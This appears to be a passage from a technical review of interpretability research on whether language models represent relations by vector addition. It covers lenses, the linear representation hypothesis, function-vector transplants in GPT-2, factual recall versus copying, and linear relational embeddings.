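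The concept lens generally worked better for relations of meaning, such as capitals and family words, while the token lens worked better for changes of form, such as *quick* to *quickly*. Plural nouns worked with either lens, but plural verbs worked only with the token lens. But for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens was better than a sum over all the heads, so the special heads were not needed.

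Several relations failed. Feucht and colleagues say they expected this for opposites, because a single step v that turns *possible* into *impossible* would also have to turn *impossible* into *possible*. Then v would equal −v, which is possible only if v is zero. This is a good argument about antonyms in general, but it explains less about the word2vec list, whose pairs all run in one direction, such as *likely* to *unlikely*. A fixed step could work for those pairs, and skip-gram got 55% of them right.

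A similar problem arises when many words share an answer. If the step from *remember* to *R* equals the step from *rabbit* to *R*, then *remember* and *rabbit* must have the same vector. Matching national parks with their states also failed, possibly because such facts are too complex for the model to encode directly as a position in the space.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The lens experiments raise the more general problem of how to decide whether one vector is near another. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) address this problem in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, where they try to make the linear representation hypothesis precise. They distinguish three claims that people have called by that name: that the differences between pairs such as *king* and *queen* all lie along one direction, that a linear probe can measure a concept,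 and that adding a vector can change a concept in the output without changing others.

They start from the last step of the model, which turns the dot products λ(x) · γ(y) into probabilities P(y | x). Here λ(x) is the final hidden state after a text x, and γ(y) is the unembedding of a word y. A concept is something that can vary while everything else stays the same, such as gender or language. It has a linear representation if there is a direction g such that, for every pair of words that differ only in this concept,

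γ(queen) − γ(king) = α g, with α > 0.

Because α may differ from pair to pair, this form of the hypothesis implies only that the steps of an analogy are parallel. A parallelogram requires them to be equally long too, which is why the arithmetic failed in the first toy example once *queen* moved to (1, −3).

The logarithm of P(queen | x) / P(king | x) is λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), which equals α λ(x) · g. A linear probe with direction g therefore predicts the log-odds between the female and the male word for every pair, up to a scale factor. Park and colleagues also prove that a matching direction exists in the space of hidden states. Adding it to λ(x) makes *queen* more likely relative to *king* but does not change the odds of *King* against *king*, because capitalisation is independent of gender.

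Distances are less straightforward, because the model's probabilities don't determine them. If we replace every unembedding γ by Aγ and every final state λ by (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix, their dot products stay the same, so the model gives exactly the same probabilities for every text. But the lengths of the word vectors and the angles between them can change. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't favour the usual Euclidean distance over any other.

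In the example with capitals, dividing the first-letter number of every word by ten and multiplying the corresponding number in the model's state by ten would leave the output unchanged. But the sum Athens − Greece + China would become (2, 1, −0.3), and its nearest word would now be *Beijing* at (2, 1, 0.2). An exact parallelogram stays exact under any A, but real ones are approximate, so the score on an analogy test depends partly on how one measures distance.

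Park and colleagues choose a measure with the property that independent concepts are perpendicular. They call it the causal inner product. If gender and language are perpendicular, the step from *king* to *queen* does not change how French a word measures. To find such a product, they assume that the concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that knowing that a randomly picked word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

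⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. The inverse gives less weight to directions along which the vocabulary varies a lot. The assumption does not settle the matter completely, since it leaves one free scale factor per dimension. The researchers set all of these to 1 and say that they have no principle for preferring this choice.

The concept lens does something similar in the middle layers. Multiplying two states by L before measuring the distance between them is the same as using LᵀL as the inner product. The increase from 47% to 80% can therefore be read as the effect of using a better inner product on the same states. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalises the point and concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the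 same.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, using only words that are single tokens. For each concept, they estimated a direction from all the word pairs but one and checked how well the remaining pair aligned with it. For 26 concepts, including country to capital, these pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was thing to part. They then added the male-to-female vector to the final hidden state for "Long live the". *Queen* or *queen* overtook *king* even when they added a small multiple of the vector, and with larger multiples *king* dropped out of the five most likely words.

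Most of these concepts come from BATS, a 2016 collection of analogies. Lee and colleagues mention that GloVe vectors scored below 30% on BATS, although they were reported to score 75% on other analogy questions. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it fits the distinction between parallel steps and equally long ones.

The evidence that independent concepts are perpendicular is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post, objects that this pattern occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. Lee and colleagues explain that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling by the covariance can make them perpendicular. The objection does not affect the evidence that the pairs align, because that test compared them with random pairs.

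The theory's scope is also narrow. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that it relies on pairs of single tokens and cannot handle ambiguous ones. It also covers only the last layer. Lee and colleagues say experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and they list the reason as an open problem.

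### Putting composed vectors into words

Nearest-neighbour tests can only return a word from a list. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by using a natural language autoencoder, in which a verbaliser writes a short description of a hidden state and a reconstructor predicts the state from that description alone. The two are trained together by reinforcement learning, and the reward is higher when the reconstructed state is closer in direction to the original. The verbaliser is trained only on real states, so its training data doesn't include sums of several states.

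The researchers used published autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, each trained on one layer of its model. They ran each of the 905 words in the word2vec test through the models separately. From the resulting hidden states they composed 30,176 vectors, such as Greece − Athens + Baghdad, whose target is *Iraq*. For each vector they sampled four descriptions and counted how often a description contained the target as a whole word.

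They did this at four token positions, the word itself and the three tokens that follow it in a chat prompt: a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the role name, and a newline. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that named the target. The figures in brackets cover only items where descriptions of the third word alone (*Baghdad*) never mentioned the target.

| Position | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
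|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word | 79.8 (79.4) | 86.5 (78.0) | 83.5 (77.0) | 80.7 (82.0) |
| Opening marker | 53.7 (46.1) | 73.5 (39.8) | 84.3 (70.1) | 92.9 (88.5) |
| Role name | 1.5 (1.4) | 0.6 (0.4) | 0.7 (0.4) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| Newline | 5.2 (4.1) | 14.8 (9.7) | 22.5 (18.8) | 87.2 (76.4) |

At the word itself, all four models gave similar results. The descriptions also reflected the signs in the sum. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word, *Athens*, but 27 to 34% mentioned *Greece* and 45 to 78% mentioned *Baghdad*, which were both added.

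The verbaliser might write *Baghdad* first and then produce *Iraq* by ordinary association. The figures in brackets control for this. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also checked the descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words. At the word's own position, 91 to 95% of these named the target, a higher share than among all descriptions, whereas association would have made the share lower. At the later positions, the results are weaker for the smaller models. In Gemma 3 12B, the rate at the opening marker falls from 73.5% to 39.8% when the researchers exclude targets that the third word evokes by itself.

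This is probably better evidence than the nearest-word tests that the target can be read from the sum, since the verbaliser could have written any word. But the criterion is lenient because a description can name several words, so one that names *Iraq* can pass even if it also names *Baghdad*. World capitals also account for 13,340 of the 30,176 vectors, and their task, naming the country of a given city, is easy.

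The verbaliser is itself a language model, so if the composed vector only conveyed something like "Baghdad, but a country", the verbaliser could supply *Iraq* from its own knowledge of geography. Neither control rules this out, because both concern the content of the description or what *Baghdad* evokes without the other two words. The controls also omit the plain sum Greece + Baghdad, so they do not show how much subtracting *Athens* contributes.

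### Who does the subtraction?

In all of these experiments, the researchers did the arithmetic. They ran *Athens*, *Greece* and *China* in separate prompts, so the model never had all three words available to combine. Park and colleagues put a vector back into the model just before the last step, and the output changed as predicted, but they did the addition themselves. The results show that the states of several models have roughly the geometry that the arithmetic needs, and that researchers can read the answer from a sum, but they are not evidence that a model ever subtracts *Greece* from *Athens*.

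Feucht and colleagues suggest a link to the model's own computation. They speculate on their project page that feed-forward networks in the later layers have learned to work with the outputs of the concept heads. If so, the vector that such a network adds to turn *Poland* into *Warsaw* might be the same as Athens − Greece transformed by the concept lens. They have not tested this.

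## Does a model add a vector to reach an answer that is not in the prompt?

Merullo and colleagues looked for vector addition in the model's own computation on three tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. In the first, the prompt gives a solved example, such as France and Paris, and then asks for the capital of another of 248 countries and territories. The second asks for the past tenses of 1,567 verbs, with prompts such as "Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I". The third comes from a puzzle in which the prompt lists coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. The list gives the colours in lower case but the solved example answers *Silver*, so the model has to turn *brown* into *Brown*.

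The researchers tested models ranging from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion. They did their detailed analysis on GPT-2 Medium, whose 24 layers they number from 0 to 23.

### From Poland to Warsaw

They applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt about Poland. Layers 0 to 11 decode as nonsense. The top token is *St* at layer 14, *Poland* from layer 15 to layer 18, and *Warsaw* from layer 19 to the end.

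Merullo and colleagues describe this as the model applying a function, get_capital(x), to an argument. They call the layers that decode as *Poland* argument formation, the switch to *Warsaw* function application, and the layers after it saturation. They traced the switch to the FFN in layer 19. The state still decodes as *Poland* after that layer's attention step, and it decodes as *Warsaw* after the FFN adds its output, o₁₉.

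The same pattern shows up in averages over many prompts, counting only those the model answered correctly. Across the layers, the argument rises in rank and then falls, while the answer rises past it, so the two curves cross in an X. Most of the models show the crossing on all three tasks, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. The crossing looks sharper in larger models, though perhaps only because more layers give more snapshots of the process. Among six further tasks, those in which several subjects share an answer, such as person to nationality, did not show the pattern.

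In GPT-2 Medium, the argument becomes the top token even when the model isn't about to answer with just the capital. Without a solved example, the model answers the question about Poland with a full sentence beginning "The", but *Poland* is still the top token for several late layers, until *The* replaces it at the last one.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) repeated the observation on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The prompts combined 15 countries with 15 phrasings such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". The country becomes visible at layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10.

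Merullo and colleagues and Lv and colleagues disagree about the last stage. Merullo and colleagues plotted ranks, and a token can keep its rank while its probability falls sharply. Lv and colleagues plotted probabilities and found that the country and the capital both become much less probable in the last two layers. In the final layer, attention heads bring in frequent tokens such as *and*, and the FFN moves the state towards an average over the whole vocabulary. When Lv and colleagues counteracted both effects, the average probability of the correct capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. The model is therefore still changing its prediction in the last layers, even though the capital stays ranked first.

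### Moving the vector to another prompt

The switch at layer 19 is arithmetic in the word2vec sense only if o₁₉ would do the same for other countries. To test this, Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium a repeating string of random words, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The repetition makes *China* the expected next token, and nothing in the string suggests capitals. They then replaced the output of every FFN from layer 18 to 23 with the vector saved from the prompt about Poland. The top token changed from *China* to *Beijing*.

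They saved one vector for each relation this way, each from a single prompt, and tested each vector on many words. Some words were of the kinds used in the original task (countries, colours and verbs), and others were of new kinds (US states, 100 words that are not colours, and 128 irregular verbs).

| Relation | Target became top token | No real effect, original kind of word | No real effect, new kind of word |
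|---|---|---|---|
| Place to capital | 21.3% | 37% | 20% |
| Lower to upper case | 53.5% | 4% | 5% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | 19% | 22% |

In most of the other cases, the target moved up without reaching the top. For capitals of countries, it went from roughly 10th place to 3rd, and for capitals of US states, from 17th to 4th. Regular verbs went from 7th to 3rd and irregular verbs from 6th to 3rd. The gains for irregular verbs suggest that the vector did more than promote the ending *-ed*, which would not have helped *went* or *took*.

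These places are easy to misread because they come from the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the target's rank, which gives first place much more weight than any other. A mean of one third corresponds to "3rd place". But if 21.3% of the targets rank first, they contribute 0.213 to that mean, and the rest average only about 0.15, which corresponds to a place between 6th and 7th. The capitals that missed first place therefore typically ranked lower than "3rd" suggests.

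Even before any intervention, with a prompt about tables and mugs, the correct capital ranked around 10th out of more than 50,000 tokens by this measure. A state that decodes as *China* evidently already gives *Beijing* a high rank, much as the answer to a word2vec analogy is often a near neighbour of the question word.

When the vector did not produce the correct capital, the top token was usually still the country and occasionally the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had learned only a weak link between some countries and their capitals. Some failures also occur because the tokenizer splits words into pieces.

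#### Why six layers?

Replacing a single FFN raised the target's rank but did not bring it to the top. The rise was about the same for any layer from 18 onwards. The researchers attribute this to the unmodified model making several similar updates in a row, each of which moves the state a little further in the same direction.

As a simplified example, suppose that *China* scores 12 and *Beijing* 8, and that each copy of the vector raises *Beijing* by 1 relative to *China*. Adding one copy narrows the gap from 4 to 3, so *China* stays on top. Adding six puts *Beijing* ahead by 2. For a less familiar country with a gap of 7, six copies would still leave the country's name ahead by 1, and the test would show little or no effect even though the vector pointed in the right direction.

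The need for six copies also makes the result harder to interpret. In the run on Poland, the model added o₁₉ once, and the FFNs in neighbouring layers added other vectors. The transplant imitates what the model does if those vectors were close to o₁₉. Otherwise, it pushes much harder in one direction than the model does.

#### Adding and subtracting the case vector

An experiment with the upper-case vector better shows how much of the FFNs' effect one vector can reproduce, because it compares the transplant with both the intact model and a model without the FFNs. GPT-2 Medium gets 41% of the original colour prompts right, but only 4.5% without the FFNs in its top third. These FFNs normally compute a different output for every input. Merullo and colleagues replaced them with the saved vector, which was the same for every prompt, and accuracy rose to 29.5%, recovering about two thirds of the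 loss.

Subtracting the vector reduced accuracy to zero because the model now wrote the colours in lower case, as expected if the vector points from lower to upper case. This result also rules out the possibility that the vector only suppressed the argument, much as the word2vec test removed the question's words from the list of possible answers. Suppressing *brown* might have left *Brown* as the most likely answer, but subtracting such a vector would strengthen whichever word the state already held and would not make the model prefer lower case.

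The capitals vector also worked on questions without a solved example in the prompt. GPT-2 Medium answered 5.6% of these questions immediately with the capital, and using the saved vector in layers 19 to 23 increased this to 33.0%. Much of the gain comes from a change in format, though, because the unmodified model often gives the capital in a full sentence instead.

The transplants worked less well in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters. The upper-case vector again had a strong effect, but the past-tense vector had a weaker effect and the capitals vector a very weak one. GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way, or the researchers may have picked the wrong layers. They had chosen the layers for GPT-2 Medium by hand, and they say the best choice often differs between models.

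### Where does Warsaw come from?

Adding a relation vector can move *Warsaw* above *Poland* in the model's ranking of possible answers, but the state for Poland must already rank *Warsaw* above *Beijing*. Lv and colleagues found a plausible source for this earlier ranking in GPT-2 small.

To find the attention heads whose outputs matter for the capital, they replaced the part of each head's output that went directly to the final state with an average over prompts about all the countries, which erases the country's identity. Two heads mattered most. Both attend to the country's name and copy it to the last position, which explains the stage at which *Poland* appears. One of them, head 8 in layer 9, also passes on some information about the right capital. If one multiplies its input at the country's position by the head's weights and reads the result with the logit lens, correct capitals appear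 among the top five tokens. Some still appear when the input is just the country's embedding, before any layer has processed it.

The FFN in layer 10 then makes the capital overtake the country. Reading its output with the logit lens reveals nothing, since neither countries nor capitals get any appreciable probability. Lv and colleagues therefore split up each FFN's output m at the last position by linear regression:

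m ≈ b + Σ_h w_h a_h + w_r r,

where a_h is the output of head h in the same layer, r is the residual stream on entry to the layer, and w_h and w_r are single numbers. The vector b is a constant, the same for all prompts. In this approximation the FFN has no lookup table. It can strengthen or weaken what the heads have written and add one fixed vector, and everything specific to Poland has to come from r and the heads.

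Replacing the FFN outputs in every layer with this approximation barely changed the average final score of the correct capital (13.08 and 13.15 in the two versions of the model). In the plane spanned by the unembeddings of a country and its capital, the constant b from layer 10 is closely aligned with the direction from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. In GPT-2 large, the constant from layer 27 gives 0.821. The complete FFN output is much less aligned, at 0.361.

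The 0.946 is less remarkable than it would be in the full 768-dimensional space, because in a plane a random direction would come this close to the target about one time in ten. The projection also discards most of b. The regression covers only 15 countries and the last position, so FFNs at the position of *Poland* may well retrieve the capital before any head reads it. Still, this is the most direct evidence of a fixed step in the model's own run, because b comes from unmodified runs and is the same for every country.

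*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) gives a similar picture of factual recall, based on prompts such as one that names an athlete and continues "plays the sport of". Some attention heads attend to the subject and bring in facts about it, whether or not they are relevant to the question. Others attend to the words for the relation, and mixed heads do both. FFNs boost many possible answers to the relation at once. The correct answer wins because it receives support from both sides, as in this example with invented scores:

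| Token | From *Poland* | From "capital of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Poland | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Polish | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Beijing | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Neither contribution picks out *Warsaw* by itself. This is still addition of concepts, much as in word2vec, where *Poland* has to be near *Warsaw* for the step from countries to capitals to reach it. But the vector in the transplant test contains less than the name get_capital suggests. It may contain little more than "a capital, and not a country", while the state for *China* supplies *Beijing*.

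### When the answer can be copied

If this mechanism serves to recall facts, it should be idle when the prompt already contains the answer. Merullo and colleagues made an extractive version of the capitals task by stating the relevant capitals in the prompt before asking the question. The top tokens in GPT-2 Medium then run as follows:

| Layer | Capital absent from prompt | Capital stated in prompt |
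|---|---|---|
| 14 | St | St |
| 15 | Poland | St |
| 16 to 18 | Poland | Warsaw |
| 19 to 23 | Warsaw | Warsaw |

When the prompt contains the capital, *Warsaw* appears three layers earlier and *Poland* never appears. The two curves also no longer cross in the averages.

Ablations support the same conclusion. The researchers removed FFNs from the top of each model downwards and measured how accuracy fell. They made an extractive version of the colour task by changing one letter, so that the solved example answers *silver* and the expected answer is *brown*, exactly as in the list. Removing 24 FFNs from BLOOM, which together hold 39 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 17 points on this version and by 73 points on the abstractive one. The paper gives both figures as percentages, but the 73 must be percentage points, because abstractive accuracy ended at 1% and a relative fall of 73% would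 mean that the full model had started below 4%.

The colour task probably exaggerates the contrast. Its extractive answer, *brown*, is also the argument that the model forms on the way to *Brown*, so a model that has lost its late FFNs and outputs the argument unchanged would get the extractive version right. The capitals task doesn't have this problem, because the argument is *Poland* and the answer to copy is *Warsaw*. All six models still lost their abstractive accuracy on capitals long before their extractive accuracy.

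So late FFNs are necessary for these abstractive tasks but mostly unnecessary for the extractive ones. The ablations alone are not evidence of vector arithmetic, because removing an FFN that stored a separate entry for each country would hurt performance in the same way. Only the transplants and the regression help determine whether the FFNs add a common vector.

### When memory and prompt disagree

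Merullo and colleagues conclude that attention copies from the prompt and FFNs recall facts from training. This is a good first approximation, but experiments in which the prompt contradicts a known fact have shown that the division is less clear-cut.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They tested every combination of country and wrong capital, 62,992 prompts in all. Pythia-1.4B, an open model from 2023, answered with the city in the prompt 26% of the time and with the true capital 43% of the time. Models answered from memory more often when the country was common in the training text. Larger models also did so more often, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. Models were more likely to copy a rare city from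 the prompt than a famous one.

The researchers then looked for single attention heads that favour one answer or the other. Multiplying the output of one head in layer 15 by −0.7 raised the share of copied answers to 86% and reduced true capitals to 4%. Attention is therefore involved in both recall and copying, much as Lv and colleagues found for the head that maps countries to capitals. Strengthening the same head only raised the share of true capitals to about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough, because the FFNs also store facts.

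They also found that this head writes mainly geographical words. It does not control truthfulness in general. The same intervention did not work on CounterFact, a collection of false statements about many subjects, where it made the model give fewer answers of either kind.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used CounterFact prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They kept 10,000 prompts for which the model could recall the true answer. GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of them, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%. In GPT-2 small, attention contributed more than the FFNs to the margin between the two answers in almost every layer.

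When the true answer won in GPT-2 small, it was mainly because of two heads near the end of the model, which account for about 70% of all the contributions that favour the true answer. Both attend to *Google*, the false answer, and lower its score, but do little to raise the score of *Apple*. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five increased the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%, and a similar change to three heads had the same result in Pythia-6.9B. Since a model can produce the remembered fact largely by subtracting the alternative, an output of *Apple* here would be poor evidence that an FFN had added something to turn *iPhone* into *Apple*.

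These heads appear to discourage copying in general rather than check facts. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiments and also tried prompts in which the statement was true. In those prompts, strengthening the heads suppressed the correct answer. The effect varied between subject areas, more so in the larger model.

A model's preference for the prompt or for memory can itself respond to an added vector. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) inserted a false answer into two kinds of sentence. One kind asserts the false fact, for example that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, lies in the Americas. The other kind mentions the Americas in an unrelated remark about gardening. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the false answer over 7,642 examples from 27 relations and subtracted the average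 for the assertions from the average for the unrelated remarks:

v = mean(unrelated) − mean(asserted).

Adding 30v to the state at the false answer made Gemma2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, disregard a confident false statement. Its rate of correct answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, rose from near zero to a peak of 66%. In up to 34% of cases, subtracting 3v made it copy from a vague statement that it would otherwise ignore. Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, since it takes a change one-tenth as large and works at several positions in the prompt. Restoring recall works only at the false answer and makes the model's text noticeably less fluent, though it had the higher peak success rate in this model. The effects were much weaker in OLMo-2 1B, a smaller model.

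The vector v changes whether the model treats a statement as relevant. It contains no answer, and the same v works for continents, birthplaces and 25 other relations. An added vector can therefore influence which source an answer comes from without being the step that turns *Poland* into *Warsaw*.

### Doesn't every transformer add?

In the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt argues against reading much into additions in the residual stream. He grants that a hidden state is the sum of the outputs of all earlier steps, but argues that this doesn't guarantee anything about what an intervention will do. If a researcher adds a vector v to the state after layer 10, every step between there and layer 20 receives a changed input, transforms it non-linearly and adds something different from before. The state after layer 20 will therefore not be the old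 state plus v, or plus some simple function of v.

Hewitt also points out that the sum is not special to transformers. In a network whose layers replace the state instead of adding to it, the state is still a weighted sum of all previous outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the others. If the formula made transformers linear in a useful sense, it would do the same for every neural network. Hewitt concludes that researchers should justify the logit lens and the practice of adding vectors by their results rather than by the architecture. Both methods may still work well, because additive solutions may be easier for networks with residual connections to learn.

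The switch at layer 19 is therefore not, by itself, evidence of arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues changed their description of the FFN's contribution from a "simple linear update" in the preprint to a "simple additive update" in the version published in June 2024.

The objection does not apply to the transplants, because nothing in the architecture implies that a vector saved from a question about Poland should turn *China* into *Beijing* among random words. A lookup table would more likely have produced *Warsaw*, or nothing sensible. The result is the kind of empirical evidence Hewitt asks for.

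His argument does limit what the transplants show about normal operation. Merullo and colleagues replaced every FFN from layer 18 onwards with a constant, which removed a main source of the non-linearity that would distort an added vector. Only attention and normalisation could still interfere with the sum. These conditions favour arithmetic, and the vector might have less effect in a model whose late FFNs operate normally.

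The hit rates support a common vector more strongly for some relations than for others. The evidence is good for upper case, where the vector made the right token the top prediction in more than half of the cases, had no effect in about one in twenty, had the opposite effect when subtracted, and also worked in GPT-J. For capital cities, the hit rate of 21.3% is far too high to be luck in so large a vocabulary, especially with a vector taken from a single prompt, and the constant that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2 small suggests the same kind of step. But the vector had essentially no effect for 37% of the countries and barely worked in GPT-J. We can reasonably conclude that GPT-2 Medium has a direction from countries to capitals and that its FFNs write something close to it, but not that this is all the model does to find a capital. Support is weakest for the past tense, where the hit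 rate was 7.8%. The vector usually moved the state towards the right form, but not far enough to make it the top prediction, so most of what the model needs to turn *abolish* into *abolished* may well differ from verb to verb.

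## Is applying a relation more than adding a fixed vector?

As the failures in Llama 2 illustrated, adding a fixed vector v cannot turn opposites into each other, because v would have to equal −v. It also cannot give different subjects the same answer, because if Argentina + v = Spanish and Mexico + v = Spanish, then Argentina and Mexico would have the same vector. Cycles cause a similar problem. If adding v turns each month into the next, adding it twelve times leads from January back to January, so 12v = 0 and v is zero.

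### What the nearest word can rescue

These derivations assume that each sum equals its target exactly. In practice the target only has to be the nearest word, which is enough to save the shared language. Suppose that the first of three numbers gives the language area (1 for Spanish, −1 for Portuguese), the second is 2 for the name of a language and 0 for a country, and the third contains whatever else distinguishes one country from another:

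| Word | Vector | After adding (0, 2, 0) | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | Spanish (1, 2, 0) |
| Mexico | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 2, −1) | Spanish (1, 2, 0) |
| Brazil | (−1, 0, 1) | (−1, 2, 1) | Portuguese (−1, 2, 0) |

Adding a fixed vector to Argentina and Mexico gives two different points, but the same word is nearest to both. A fixed vector can therefore give the same answer for many subjects, as long as those subjects are already close together in the relevant respect.

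Cycles are harder to save. Let w be the step from one month to the next. For the sum to end up closer to the next month than to the month it started from, v − w must be shorter than v, which means that

v · w > ½ |w|².

So v · w has to be positive for each of the twelve steps. But the steps lead back to January, so they add up to zero, and so do the twelve dot products. The dot products therefore can't all be positive, and the vector must fail for at least one month. For example, if the months lay on a straight line, a single vector could work for eleven of them and would fail at December. Opposites form a cycle of two words, so a fixed vector can work in at most one direction.

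The same argument applies to a language model's scores if, before the vector is added, each state gives its own word a higher score than the next word. The word2vec rule that excludes the question's words from the possible answers can hide this failure.

### Tasks without the crossing

Merullo and colleagues looked for the crossing of argument and answer (such as *Poland* and *Warsaw*) in six other tasks, again giving GPT-2 Medium one solved example per prompt.

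| Task | Type of relation | Accuracy | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to nationality | Many-to-one | 73.2% | No |
| Country to language | Many-to-many | 71.2% | No |
| Animal to category | Many-to-many | 30.4% | No |
| Noun to plural | One-to-one | 51.6% | Mixed |
| Verb to third person | One-to-one | 22.4% | Yes |
| Adjective to *un-* form | One-to-one | 12.0% | Yes |

GPT-2 Medium is good at naming nationalities and languages, so it must have a way of answering that doesn't first make the argument its top prediction. Comparing languages with capitals is the most informative because the subjects are countries in both tasks. The model predicts the country's name before it settles on the capital but not before it settles on the language, and the subject words can't explain that difference.

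Merullo and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is specific to one-to-one relations, and they point out that word embeddings also have trouble with other relations. But the evidence for this general rule is limited to three tasks of each kind, and plurals fit it poorly. In the text, they count plurals among the tasks with the crossing, but in a figure caption they call the results "mostly negative" because the pattern appears only some of the time. The algebra doesn't require the rule either, since adding a fixed vector could take several inputs to the language they share, as long as the word nearest the result counts as the answer.

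### A matrix and a shift

Multiplying by a matrix before adding the vector removes all of these obstacles. In the example with languages, a matrix can multiply the third number by 0, so that Argentina and Mexico land on exactly the same point. Multiplying a number by −1 can swap two opposites. A matrix that rotates the circle of months by 30 degrees turns each month into the next and returns to January after twelve steps. The general form is

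o ≈ W s + b,

where s is the subject's vector, o the answer's, W a matrix and b a shift. Plain vector addition is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a map of this kind can replace most of a model's computation. They call it a linear relational embedding, after a 2001 proposal by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton that used a matrix without a shift. For a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", s is the middle-layer hidden state at the last token of the name, and o is the final state from which the model predicts *trumpet*. The layers in between compute o from s with a non-linear function F.

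The researchers did not train W. They read it from the model as the Jacobian of F, a table that gives, for every number in s and every number in o, how much the second changes when the first changes slightly. Near a particular subject s₀, the standard first-order approximation is

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = W s + b, with b = F(s₀) − W s₀.

They computed W and b at eight subjects for each relation, averaged them, and applied the result to new subjects. If F is strongly curved, its slope at eight musicians will be of little use for approximating F at a ninth.

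The slopes came out too small, which the researchers attribute to layer normalisation. For capitals, the actual change from one country to another was about four times what W predicted. The researchers therefore multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J, so the map is not purely the model's own local derivative.

#### How often the map agrees with the model

Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top token. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model answered correctly and comparing only the first token of each answer. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. The table shows faithfulness for four relations, along with the success rate of an editing test.

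| Relation | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 93% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 84% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 78% | 90% |
| Person to occupation | 41% | 55% |

No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% on the relation between a company and its chief executive, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies. The linear methods failed most clearly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

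In the editing test, they ran the map backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final state for a guitarist, o′, and computed which change in s should produce it:

Δs = W⁺(o′ − o),

where W⁺ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W. They added Δs to the state for *Miles Davis* and let the rest of the model run normally. The edit counts as successful if *guitar* becomes the top token. So W identifies parts of the subject's state that the answer really depends on. Edits succeeded more often than the map predicted answers for almost every relation, so a map can point in a useful direction even when it is a poor substitute for the full computation.

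#### How much does the matrix contribute?

Hernandez and colleagues compared the map with a version that has no matrix and only adds the average difference between o and s, as word2vec arithmetic would. They report that this version had low faithfulness and conclude that the matrix is necessary.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tested the matrix and the shift separately on relations from the BATS analogy collection. In GPT-J, the matrix alone reached 90% faithfulness on 14 relations between word forms, such as singular to plural, and adding the shift raised this only to 95%. The shift alone could not reproduce these relations. On relations of meaning and world knowledge, the matrix alone reached 40%, and the two together reached 61%. In a test of Llama-7B in several languages, however, the shift alone did better than the matrix alone on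 the colours of things, at 45% against 19%, and the two together reached 70%.

A shift does fairly well on colour, a many-to-one relation because many things share a colour, but fails on plurals, which are one-to-one. This is almost the reverse of what the algebra suggests. The number of possible answers may matter more than whether the relation is many-to-one or one-to-one. A vector that makes all colour words more likely leaves only about a dozen candidates, and the most common colour will often be right. Making all plurals more likely still leaves thousands of candidates, so the matrix has to preserve the identity of the original noun.

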